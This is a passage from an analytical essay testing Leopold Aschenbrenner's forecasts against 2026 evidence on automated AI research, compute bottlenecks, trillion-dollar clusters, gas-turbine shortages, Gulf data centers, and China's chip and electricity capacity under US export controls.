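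That extrapolation is probably too optimistic for frontier research. The problems came with a quick, reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. All the experiments also fit on one chip, so nobody had to predict how a small result would carry over to a huge model. The models have quickly learned to match an expert's result with less compute, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

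The tests also bear on the particular savings that Aschenbrenner expects:

- **Intuition:** Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best had closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score would equal the previous one) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend they would close 90 percent of it in October 2030, later than his timetable for the tenfold pace.
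- **More thinking:** Aschenbrenner imagines automated researchers making up for scarce compute by thinking 1,000 times as much as people. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it used compute 1.38 times as well, but the interval of 0.86x to 2.18x includes no gain at all.
- **New ideas:** None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a structural component that was new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either. The models saved compute by tuning, combining and adapting known methods, which may not be enough for a decade of progress.

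Weaker research agents gained little from better hardware or longer runs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when agents moved to faster chips, the average review score of their papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents usually stopped improving after about nine hours and used the remaining time for retries, debugging and similar experiments. These agents lacked good judgment, and better judgment would get more out of the same chips, as Aschenbrenner says. A lab whose researchers already chose experiments well would gain much less from better judgment.

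Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes with each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff only if this gain is at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that it has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. A shortage of experiment compute would eventually lower the gain. Outsiders could detect this only if the labs published what they spend on experiments over time, which the team asks them to do.

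The evidence is therefore mixed, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes. A tenfold pace is possible, but it requires either an elasticity higher than most measured elsewhere in the economy or experiments that need less and less compute relative to the models they are meant to improve.

### What scarce compute means for the lead

If experiment compute is the bottleneck, a stolen automated researcher would give China more research labor than it could use, and each side's rate of progress would depend on how many chips it had. Suppose China had a fifth of the leader's chips and progress was proportional to chips. If the two started level and the leader gained 5 OOMs in a year, China would gain one and finish the year 4 OOMs behind.

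Chips matter even if labor easily replaces experiments, because automated researchers run on chips too. But a country with fewer chips can then compensate with better algorithms. If it had a method that let automated researchers run on a tenth of the chips, it could match the number of researchers of a rival that had ten times as many chips but lacked the method. If experiments are the bottleneck, the same method would speed up research very little. Scarce experiment compute therefore strengthens the case for export controls relative to the case for guarding the models.

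Secrets about which experiments worked are an exception. They become more valuable when experiments are scarce, because a follower who has them can skip the failures. Denain and Wu suggest that a competitor could reproduce a leader's results this way for a fraction of the cost. They expected such followers to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so data from three companies can't show whether the pattern holds generally.

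The leader's advantage in chips may also help less than its size suggests. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a bigger cluster can run more experiments at once, but it doesn't give researchers more rounds to learn from the results. If each step has to wait for the one before, a country with five times the chips will make less than five times the progress.

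## Trillion-dollar clusters, American electricity and data-center location

Progress in AI depends on chips, which need buildings and electricity. In the chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster," Aschenbrenner forecasts how large clusters of AI chips will grow and argues that American natural gas could power them. He wants all the clusters to be located in the United States or in close democratic allies.

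### The schedule and the record so far

Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and extends the trend in training compute, half an order of magnitude a year, so the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years. He measures clusters in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which he rates at two to three A100s. An H100 costs about $25,000 and chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, so a cluster of 10,000 costs about $500 million. At that price, a cluster of 100 million would cost $5 trillion. He expects a dollar to buy about 35 percent more computing power each year, which over six years would reduce the cost to roughly $800 billion. He allows one kilowatt of electricity per chip, including cooling and networking.

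The last column of the table gives the largest single site for each date in data from Epoch AI.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Largest site, built or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | (starting point) |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 (Colossus 1, September 2024) |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.1 million (Colossus 2, projected for July 2026) |
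| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion, projected for January 2028) |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | none |

The last row is the trillion-dollar cluster. Running all year, it would use:

100 GW × 8,760 hours = 876 TWh

The United States generates about 4,250 TWh of electricity a year, and one trillion-dollar cluster would use 21 percent of it. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less. He expects the trillion-dollar cluster to train and run superintelligence, or to produce AGI if that proves harder than he thinks.

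Aschenbrenner's schedule has held up well to 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, close to the half an OOM (3.2x) a year in his schedule. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest site by electricity in November 2026, at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 946 MW. These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, for which Epoch usually adds 20 to 40 percent, so both sites were past a gigawatt by Aschenbrenner's way of counting. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

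Aschenbrenner forecast the size of training clusters, but a company can divide a site among many jobs or use it to serve customers. The New Carlisle site reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, which matches his trend for that date, but the largest training runs that companies had acknowledged by then used 100,000 to 150,000 chips.

The forecast for 2028 looks too high. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of that year, less than a quarter of the forecast 10 GW. The shortfall in computing power is smaller, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If Hyperion fits 3.7 million H100-equivalents into its planned 1,632 MW, or 0.44 kW each, Fairwater would hold about 5 million at the same ratio, half of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

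One project comes close to 10 GW. SoftBank has ordered equipment from the turbine maker GE Vernova for a power plant and data center on a single site in Ohio that would draw just under 8 GW. According to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*, deliveries will not pick up until 2028 and 2029. SoftBank also took a $3.7 billion charge in November 2026 after revising its purchasing plans for data centers, including this one.

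A smaller cluster would delay Aschenbrenner's timetable by months. His best guess for the end of 2027 allowed for a cluster a thousand times the size of GPT-4's, or about 10 million H100-equivalents. With 3.7 million, the leader would be 0.4 orders of magnitude short, or about ten months behind at the usual growth rate of physical compute.

Spending has so far met Aschenbrenner's forecast. He put worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028. Quartz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and cites a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Tom's Hardware later put the four companies' plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. Some of that money goes to things other than AI, but the total leaves out other companies and governments. From $725 billion,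 spending would have to grow by two-thirds a year to reach $2 trillion in 2028.

Aschenbrenner argues that economies have invested on this scale before. He expected AI investment to reach a trillion dollars a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of American GDP. British investors put a total of about 40 percent of a year's GDP into railways over the 1840s.

### One cluster and the whole fleet

Most of the world's AI chips are outside the largest cluster. Epoch's method note, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts the chips sold worldwide through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. A site with 1.1 million has about 5 percent of that. At one kilowatt each, all the chips together would draw 20 GW, or 4 percent of average American generation. Aschenbrenner forecast that chips worldwide would draw the equivalent of 5 percent of American generation in 2026.

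In 2024, by Aschenbrenner's account, Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters and used most of the others to serve users. Copies of an automated researcher, once it has been trained, don't need to share a building. His estimate of 100 million automated researchers assumed a lab with about 30 million A100s, equivalent to 10 to 15 million H100s. If the world's fleet doubles every year, it will reach the equivalent of about 80 million H100s by the end of 2027. The lab would need between an eighth and a fifth of that fleet, which is a lot for one company, but it wouldn't need a 10 GW cluster.

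Training is harder to spread out. Aschenbrenner calls whether it can be done a key uncertainty, because a lab could find 10 GW much more easily if it could divide the power among a hundred places. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that large training runs work best with the chips close together, and that splitting a run across sites can reduce performance.

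If labs can overcome that, the forecast for 2028 looks much better. The five largest sites on Epoch's list of planned capacity add up to 9.1 GW, but they serve rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Only a merged project, like the government effort that Aschenbrenner predicts, could use all five for one model.

### The natural-gas plan

Aschenbrenner considers power probably the biggest constraint on supply. American electricity generation had grown by barely 5 percent in a decade, there was little spare capacity, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years. He proposes natural gas instead, and his plan for 100 GW goes like this:

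- **Wells:** A new well in the Marcellus shale, around Pennsylvania, produces about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. He thinks 1,200 new wells would be enough.
- **Rigs:** One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs would finish in ten months. The region had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019.
- **Power plants:** At under $1,000 per kilowatt, 100 GW of plants would cost about $100 billion. Builders can finish a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, in about two years.

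The number of wells is too low by his own figures. He says a cubic foot of gas generates about 0.13 kWh, and 1,200 wells would produce 12 billion cubic feet a day:

12 billion × 0.13 kWh / 24 hours = 65 GW

Reaching 100 GW would take about 1,850 wells, or 1,440 if all the plants were as efficient as the combined-cycle plants Aschenbrenner describes. Replacing the gas used would also take more than the two new wells a month he estimates. A well produces about 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, so burning even 12 billion a day would require 18 new wells a month, which would take six rigs instead of one. These mistakes hardly matter, since 40 rigs could still drill 1,850 wells in about 15 months.

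The main difficulty is getting turbines, which Aschenbrenner expected to be harder than getting gas but still "doable." By July 2026 GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company expects to have more than 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026 and at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, according to Reuters.

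GE Vernova would be practically sold out of gas turbines through 2032 once its orders reach 150 GW, according to a summary of a German article, HeadTopics' *GE VERNOVA*. That would imply deliveries of about 30 GW a year, so one 100 GW cluster would take more than three years of the company's output. Data center operators are only about a fifth of its gas customers, ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports. Other manufacturers also make turbines, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is upgrading its factories. Even so, a developer who orders a turbine from GE Vernova now may wait five years for it, while Aschenbrenner's two-year construction schedule assumes it will be available.

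Higher prices are a smaller problem. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Even if the cost of the whole plant rose by half, the gas plants for a trillion-dollar cluster would cost only $150 billion.

According to The National, about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting for a grid connection in the United States, which is nearly five times average American generation. New AI campuses can wait years for power. A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating electricity on site, as SoftBank plans to do in Ohio, but it then needs turbines.

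Aschenbrenner says the barriers to building in America are "entirely self-made." He blames climate commitments, slow permits, utility regulation and environmental review, and wants the federal government to override them. That would help with power lines and grid connections, but it wouldn't supply the turbines. A government that put AI on a wartime footing could move data centers ahead of other customers waiting for turbines. Utilities and factories would then go without, and the turbines would still arrive over several years.

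Solar power is a better alternative than it seemed in 2024, when Aschenbrenner called it "rougher than natural gas." The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a $6.1 billion plant, due in 2027 according to The National, with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. The plant costs about six times as much as a gas plant. But at Aschenbrenner's prices a 1 GW cluster costs about $50 billion, so the solar plant would add only 12 percent, and a company in a race might pay that to avoid a five-year wait. American sites with less sun would need more panels and batteries.

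On this evidence, a 100 GW cluster by 2030 is very unlikely, and a 10 GW cluster on one site in 2028 is unlikely. These delays could shrink the American lead, depending on whether China faces similar limits on power and chips.

### Why he wants the clusters at home

Aschenbrenner compares having chip factories abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and having AGI data centers abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. He would leave much of the chipmaking to allies such as Japan and South Korea.

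Aschenbrenner worries about theft, seizure and leverage. Someone on site might, for example, steal a model's weights by reading the electrical signals that a computer gives off. Even without stealing or seizing anything, a host country could use the possibility as leverage, as Middle Eastern states used oil in the 1970s.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits the weights better than the chips. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, and the owner may never notice because the original is still there. A host country that seizes the building without the weights gets a large number of chips, but their American makers can refuse to supply spare parts. The danger therefore depends heavily on what a company runs at the site. A thief gains much less from a site that only serves models already on sale than from one that trains the next model or runs automated researchers.

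The first argument for building in the Gulf is speed. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together, which The National describes as a bigger advantage than the energy itself. The country doesn't have much spare electricity. It used about 173 TWh in 2025, and a 5 GW campus at full load would raise that by a quarter. The same campus would use about 1 percent of US electricity generation.

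The Gulf's state investment funds are also helping to pay for AI infrastructure in the United States, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Business ties are another argument, because a country that depends on American chips and models has more to lose from a break with Washington and less reason to buy from China. On November 2, 2026, for example, the Emirati state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's software to coordinate its production and commercial work.

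Aschenbrenner proposes that the democracies offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence even with non-democracies, if those countries give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. But he objects to putting the computing clusters within an autocrat's reach.

### The Gulf campuses in late 2026

The UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi in May 2025 under the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a government agreement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads a consortium with American partners and is building the first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

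In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that Amazon's services there had still not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a target and showed a map of the site, which is next to an air base where American aircraft are stationed. The three dangers Aschenbrenner describes all come from the host country or from a thief, and he doesn't discuss an attack by a third country in this part of his argument.

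The UAE has since been redesigning the project to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Stan describes proposals to put some facilities underground and the most sensitive military work inside mountains, with air defenses around the sites. Reuters could not establish whether the new plan had been approved or how it would change the cost and schedule. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

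The first phase is going ahead. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work "never stopped," and reports that the first 200 MW were almost finished in October. Later that month, The National called the progress unclear. Epoch AI projects 250,000 H100-equivalents at the site in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028, but the war makes the second figure doubtful.

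UA.News reports that Saudi Arabia has also brought in American technology companies, but Epoch AI's data includes neither a Saudi site nor the 1.4 million-chip cluster in Kuwait that Aschenbrenner mentioned as a rumor in 2024. Epoch doesn't track every site, but it looks for the largest ones and lists a planned site once construction has started. The five largest planned sites are all in the United States, so Aschenbrenner's fear that America would drive the main AI data centers to the Middle East has not come true so far.

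### What location is worth in months

If Stargate UAE reaches 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 and the world's fleet has grown to 80 million by then, the site will hold 2.5 percent of the total. A fleet that doubles every year grows by that much in about two weeks. A full 5 GW of the same kind of chips would be 10 million H100-equivalents, or about two months of growth. These figures are upper limits on what the Gulf could add, because without it companies would find power elsewhere for some of the chips. American companies would lose roughly the same amounts if Iran destroyed the sites.

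Seizing Stargate UAE could help a rival more than it would hurt the United States. A rival with 16 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the world's fleet, would enlarge its fleet by 12.5 percent. If its own fleet also doubled every year, the seizure would put it two months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

Theft could reduce the lead far more than either. A thief who copied the leader's best model would wipe out the lead in models, which for released models was six to eight months in 2026. But building in the Gulf adds to this risk only if the best weights are stored there and are easier to steal there than in America. A lab could avoid most of the added risk by keeping its unreleased models in America and using the Gulf's electricity to serve customers.

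## Whether China can match American chips and electricity

Aschenbrenner argues that China could outbuild the United States. He treats chips mainly as an expense China can afford, and electricity as the real limit, which China is better at overcoming. Figures from 2025 and 2026 support him on electricity but not on chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and it cannot get enough memory to make many more chips.

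### The case for outbuilding

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometers, and a smaller number means more transistors fit on a chip. By 2024 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could make 7-nanometer chips. Aschenbrenner argues that 7 nanometers is enough, since Nvidia's A100 was a 7-nanometer chip. SMIC made Huawei's Ascend 910B, which cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. Nvidia's H100 was perhaps three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse in performance per dollar.

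Aschenbrenner also thinks China could absorb much higher chip manufacturing costs. Making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20 percent of its price. Chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center, so manufacturing them accounts for at most about 11 percent. If manufacturing cost China three times as much, the data center would cost about 22 percent more. If it cost ten times as much, the data center would cost about double, which a government that considered the race vital could still afford.

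All this assumes that China can get as many chips as it is willing to pay for. Aschenbrenner calls the number of 7-nanometer chips China could produce a critical open question. He mentions in a footnote that Huawei still relied on Western memory, which has turned out to limit China's chip supply more than price does.

### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

Aschenbrenner's estimate of how much more computing costs on Chinese chips has held up fairly well. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300. The B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic and costs about twice as much, so it does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The speed of running a model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the two chips are about equal in memory speed per dollar. But Epoch assumed Huawei's price, and Nvidia's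 better software widens the gap in practice.

Huawei is much further behind in volume. Epoch expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its share of computing power reaches only 6 percent.

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory, which is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer. The rest depend on the stockpile or on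 smuggling.

The processors themselves are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascends a year if it used all of that capacity for them, but it has other customers, including Cambricon, a rival designer. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that an Ascend takes eight months from wafer to finished product, compared with three at TSMC.

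Huawei's past output makes Chinese chip manufacturing look stronger than it was. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that much of the company's production in 2024 and 2025 used a stockpile of more than 2.9 million processors made by TSMC.

Aschenbrenner was roughly right that 7 nanometers is enough to make a useful processor. But Nvidia keeps improving, and the United States restricts sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, to China. Epoch expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area until 2030, and Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7x to 17.5x in 2027.

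China's memory shortage should ease as its largest memory maker, CXMT, expands. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers could give Huawei, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computation per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

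### Buying American chips

China could make up some of the shortage with imports. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips in 2022 but loosened the rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States.

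The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Sales on that scale did not happen. The United States approved more than 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. But on July 14, 2026, the Commerce official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal," as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He said only a very small quantity had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

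By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and let in the first H200s only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. According to Financial Express, by November several large companies had received about 10,000 each and about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. If the Hong Kong figure is right, Beijing was holding back two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in the whole year. But at $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October.

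Nvidia then told investors on November 17 that it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. It gave no reason.

### Smuggling and renting

Smuggling has supplied far more chips than the H200 licenses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and journalists say went missing on the way to other countries, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by how much each sells. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to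 light, which could be from 10 to 80 percent.

Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November 16, 2026. The Trump administration then restricted chip sales to foreign data centers that plan to serve Chinese companies remotely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) mentions a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue the following year. At $40,000 a chip, that is 1.1 to 1.6 million chips, each much faster than an H100. Some of those data centers would also have served other customers,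 so this is an upper limit on what Chinese companies would have rented. Even so, they may have been about to get more computing power by renting abroad than Huawei could supply.

### Each country's share of the world's computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimates national shares of AI computing power by adding up the performance of all known clusters. As of May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of this performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same kind of data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China reveals little about its clusters.

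The other way is to follow the chips, as Epoch AI's newer count does using customs records and estimates of Chinese production. By that count, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The drop from 15 to 10 percent does not show that China lost ground, because the methods differ. The lower figure fits Epoch's smuggling estimate. If the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, or 10 percent of the 20.2 million sold worldwide. Measured by electricity use, China's share was around 11 percent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

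China's share of the world's new AI computing power is likely to shrink. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of new chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5x a year, while the number of chips Huawei makes will not quite double in 2026. If Huawei supplied all of China's new chips that year and Nvidia supplied everyone else's, China's share would fall below 7 percent. Counting smuggled chips would raise that figure, and counting chips from Google and Amazon would lower it.

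### Chinese electricity

Aschenbrenner was right that China can build power capacity quickly. Official Chinese statistics show that the country's generating capacity grew by about 1,660 GW in the ten years to the end of 2023. That is more than the total capacity of the United States, which was about 1,200 GW according to its Energy Information Administration.

Capacity is what a power plant can produce at full output, but a data center needs energy at all hours. Solar accounts for most of China's recent capacity additions, and a gigawatt of solar panels there produces about a seventh of a gigawatt on average. But China's annual generation also rose by about 4,000 TWh over those ten years, nearly as much as the United States generates in a year. The table gives rounded official figures, and the American ones leave out small rooftop solar systems.

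| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2024 | 430 GW | 49 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 540 GW | 53 GW |
| Electricity generated in 2024 | 10,100 TWh | 4,300 TWh |
| Increase in generation from 2023 to 2024 | 630 TWh | 120 TWh |

In 2024, China added about nine times as much generating capacity as the United States, but its electricity output grew only about five times as much. China's increase of 630 TWh averages 72 GW over the year, compared with 14 GW for the American increase.

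### Which runs out first

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses about three times as much power as the world average for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. The world average is about 0.7 kW, based on the 15 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Aschenbrenner had guessed that Chinese chips might need twice as much power for the same computing.

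Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are worth 0.59 H100s each. Cooling and other overheads add about 30 percent to the power they need:

1.5 million × 0.59 × 2.1 kW × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 GW

Over a year that is 21 TWh. At the 2024 rate of growth, China adds that much annual generation in 12 days.

China would need far more chips before electricity became its main limit. If AI could use China's entire 72 GW increase, that would power another 26 million H100-equivalents a year, about 30 times what Huawei will make in 2026. The much smaller US increase could power about 24 million H100-equivalents if each needed as little electricity as those planned for Meta's Hyperion site. Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 is close to that number, so electricity is a much tighter limit for the United States than for China.

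The cluster Aschenbrenner projects for 2028 has the equivalent of 10 million H100s. With Huawei's chips it would need 27 GW of power instead of 10, which China could add in less than five months. But Huawei would need more than 11 years to make the chips at its 2026 rate, so China could not build the cluster by 2028 from Huawei's production, even if the chips were free.

### Why the year matters

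The table applies the same calculation to Epoch's scenarios for Huawei.

| Scenario | H100-equivalents made that year | Compared with Nvidia | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% | 2.4 GW |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 1% | 2.7 GW |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 11% | 30 GW |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | 33–49 GW |

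Epoch calls the smuggling scenario implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. The 2030 scenario assumes that China's HBM production grows 18-fold in four years, and in that case power could begin to matter. Epoch's projection for the next building at Horinger, which will use newer Ascends, works out to about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the chips in the 2030 scenario would need 57 to 85 GW, about as much as China's total increase in generation in 2024.

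China may have its own EUV machines after 2030, though Epoch thinks it unlikely to have them sooner. A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China could then overtake the United States in computing power, because America would also be running short of electricity. This is speculative, but it raises a problem for Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence before the end of the decade, while China is short of chips. He considers the slower timetable that would let China outbuild the United States less likely.

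All these scenarios also assume that American controls on memory and manufacturing equipment hold. If China could buy HBM freely, Huawei could produce many more chips within a year or two, because SMIC has spare capacity to make processors. If China could buy Nvidia's best chips, its electricity would become the advantage that Aschenbrenner describes.

### Do the controls work?

CFR and Epoch AI both think export controls hold China back. CFR argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch's figures do not support that claim, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's output that year. But Huawei has no way to grow a hundredfold by 2027, so CFR's broader point still holds.

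Others think the controls mainly push China to replace American chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

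There is little evidence on how well Chinese chips handle training. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for some of the training. But Ryan Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei's announcement did not specify whether this included the expensive first stage. DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a training run to finish. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* blames unstable, badly documented software and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

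Defenders of the substitution view reply that this will change because Chinese labs now have no choice but to use Huawei's chips. The labs' complaints, they say, help Huawei fix its software, as American labs' complaints once helped Nvidia, and Epoch accepts that this could happen. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, also argues that comparing single chips is misleading because Huawei can connect thousands of weaker ones. Its next system will link up to 8,192 chips, equivalent to only about 4,000 H100s. Good networking could help a Chinese lab train a large model, but it does not increase the number of chips.

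When Washington licensed H200 sales to China, Beijing blocked most of them to protect its own industry. Huang had said that selling American chips would keep Chinese customers from switching to Chinese ones, but the United States apparently cannot prevent the switch by offering to sell. Controls on finished chips may therefore have mattered less in 2026 than either side assumed, apart from their effect on smuggling and rental. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment matter more, because China cannot yet make enough of either.

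The controls have thus created a market for Chinese chips while limiting how many China can make. In the late 2020s, the period Aschenbrenner cares about, the limit on production matters more. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling significantly undermines the controls. Smuggled chips probably supplied a third of China's computing power, but even with them China had about a tenth of the world's total.

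China could therefore "outbuild" the United States in power but not in chips, at least until 2030. It could supply the electricity for a cluster of the size Aschenbrenner forecasts, but it could not equip the cluster without American chips or foreign memory.

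## How long secrets and models stay out of a rival's hands

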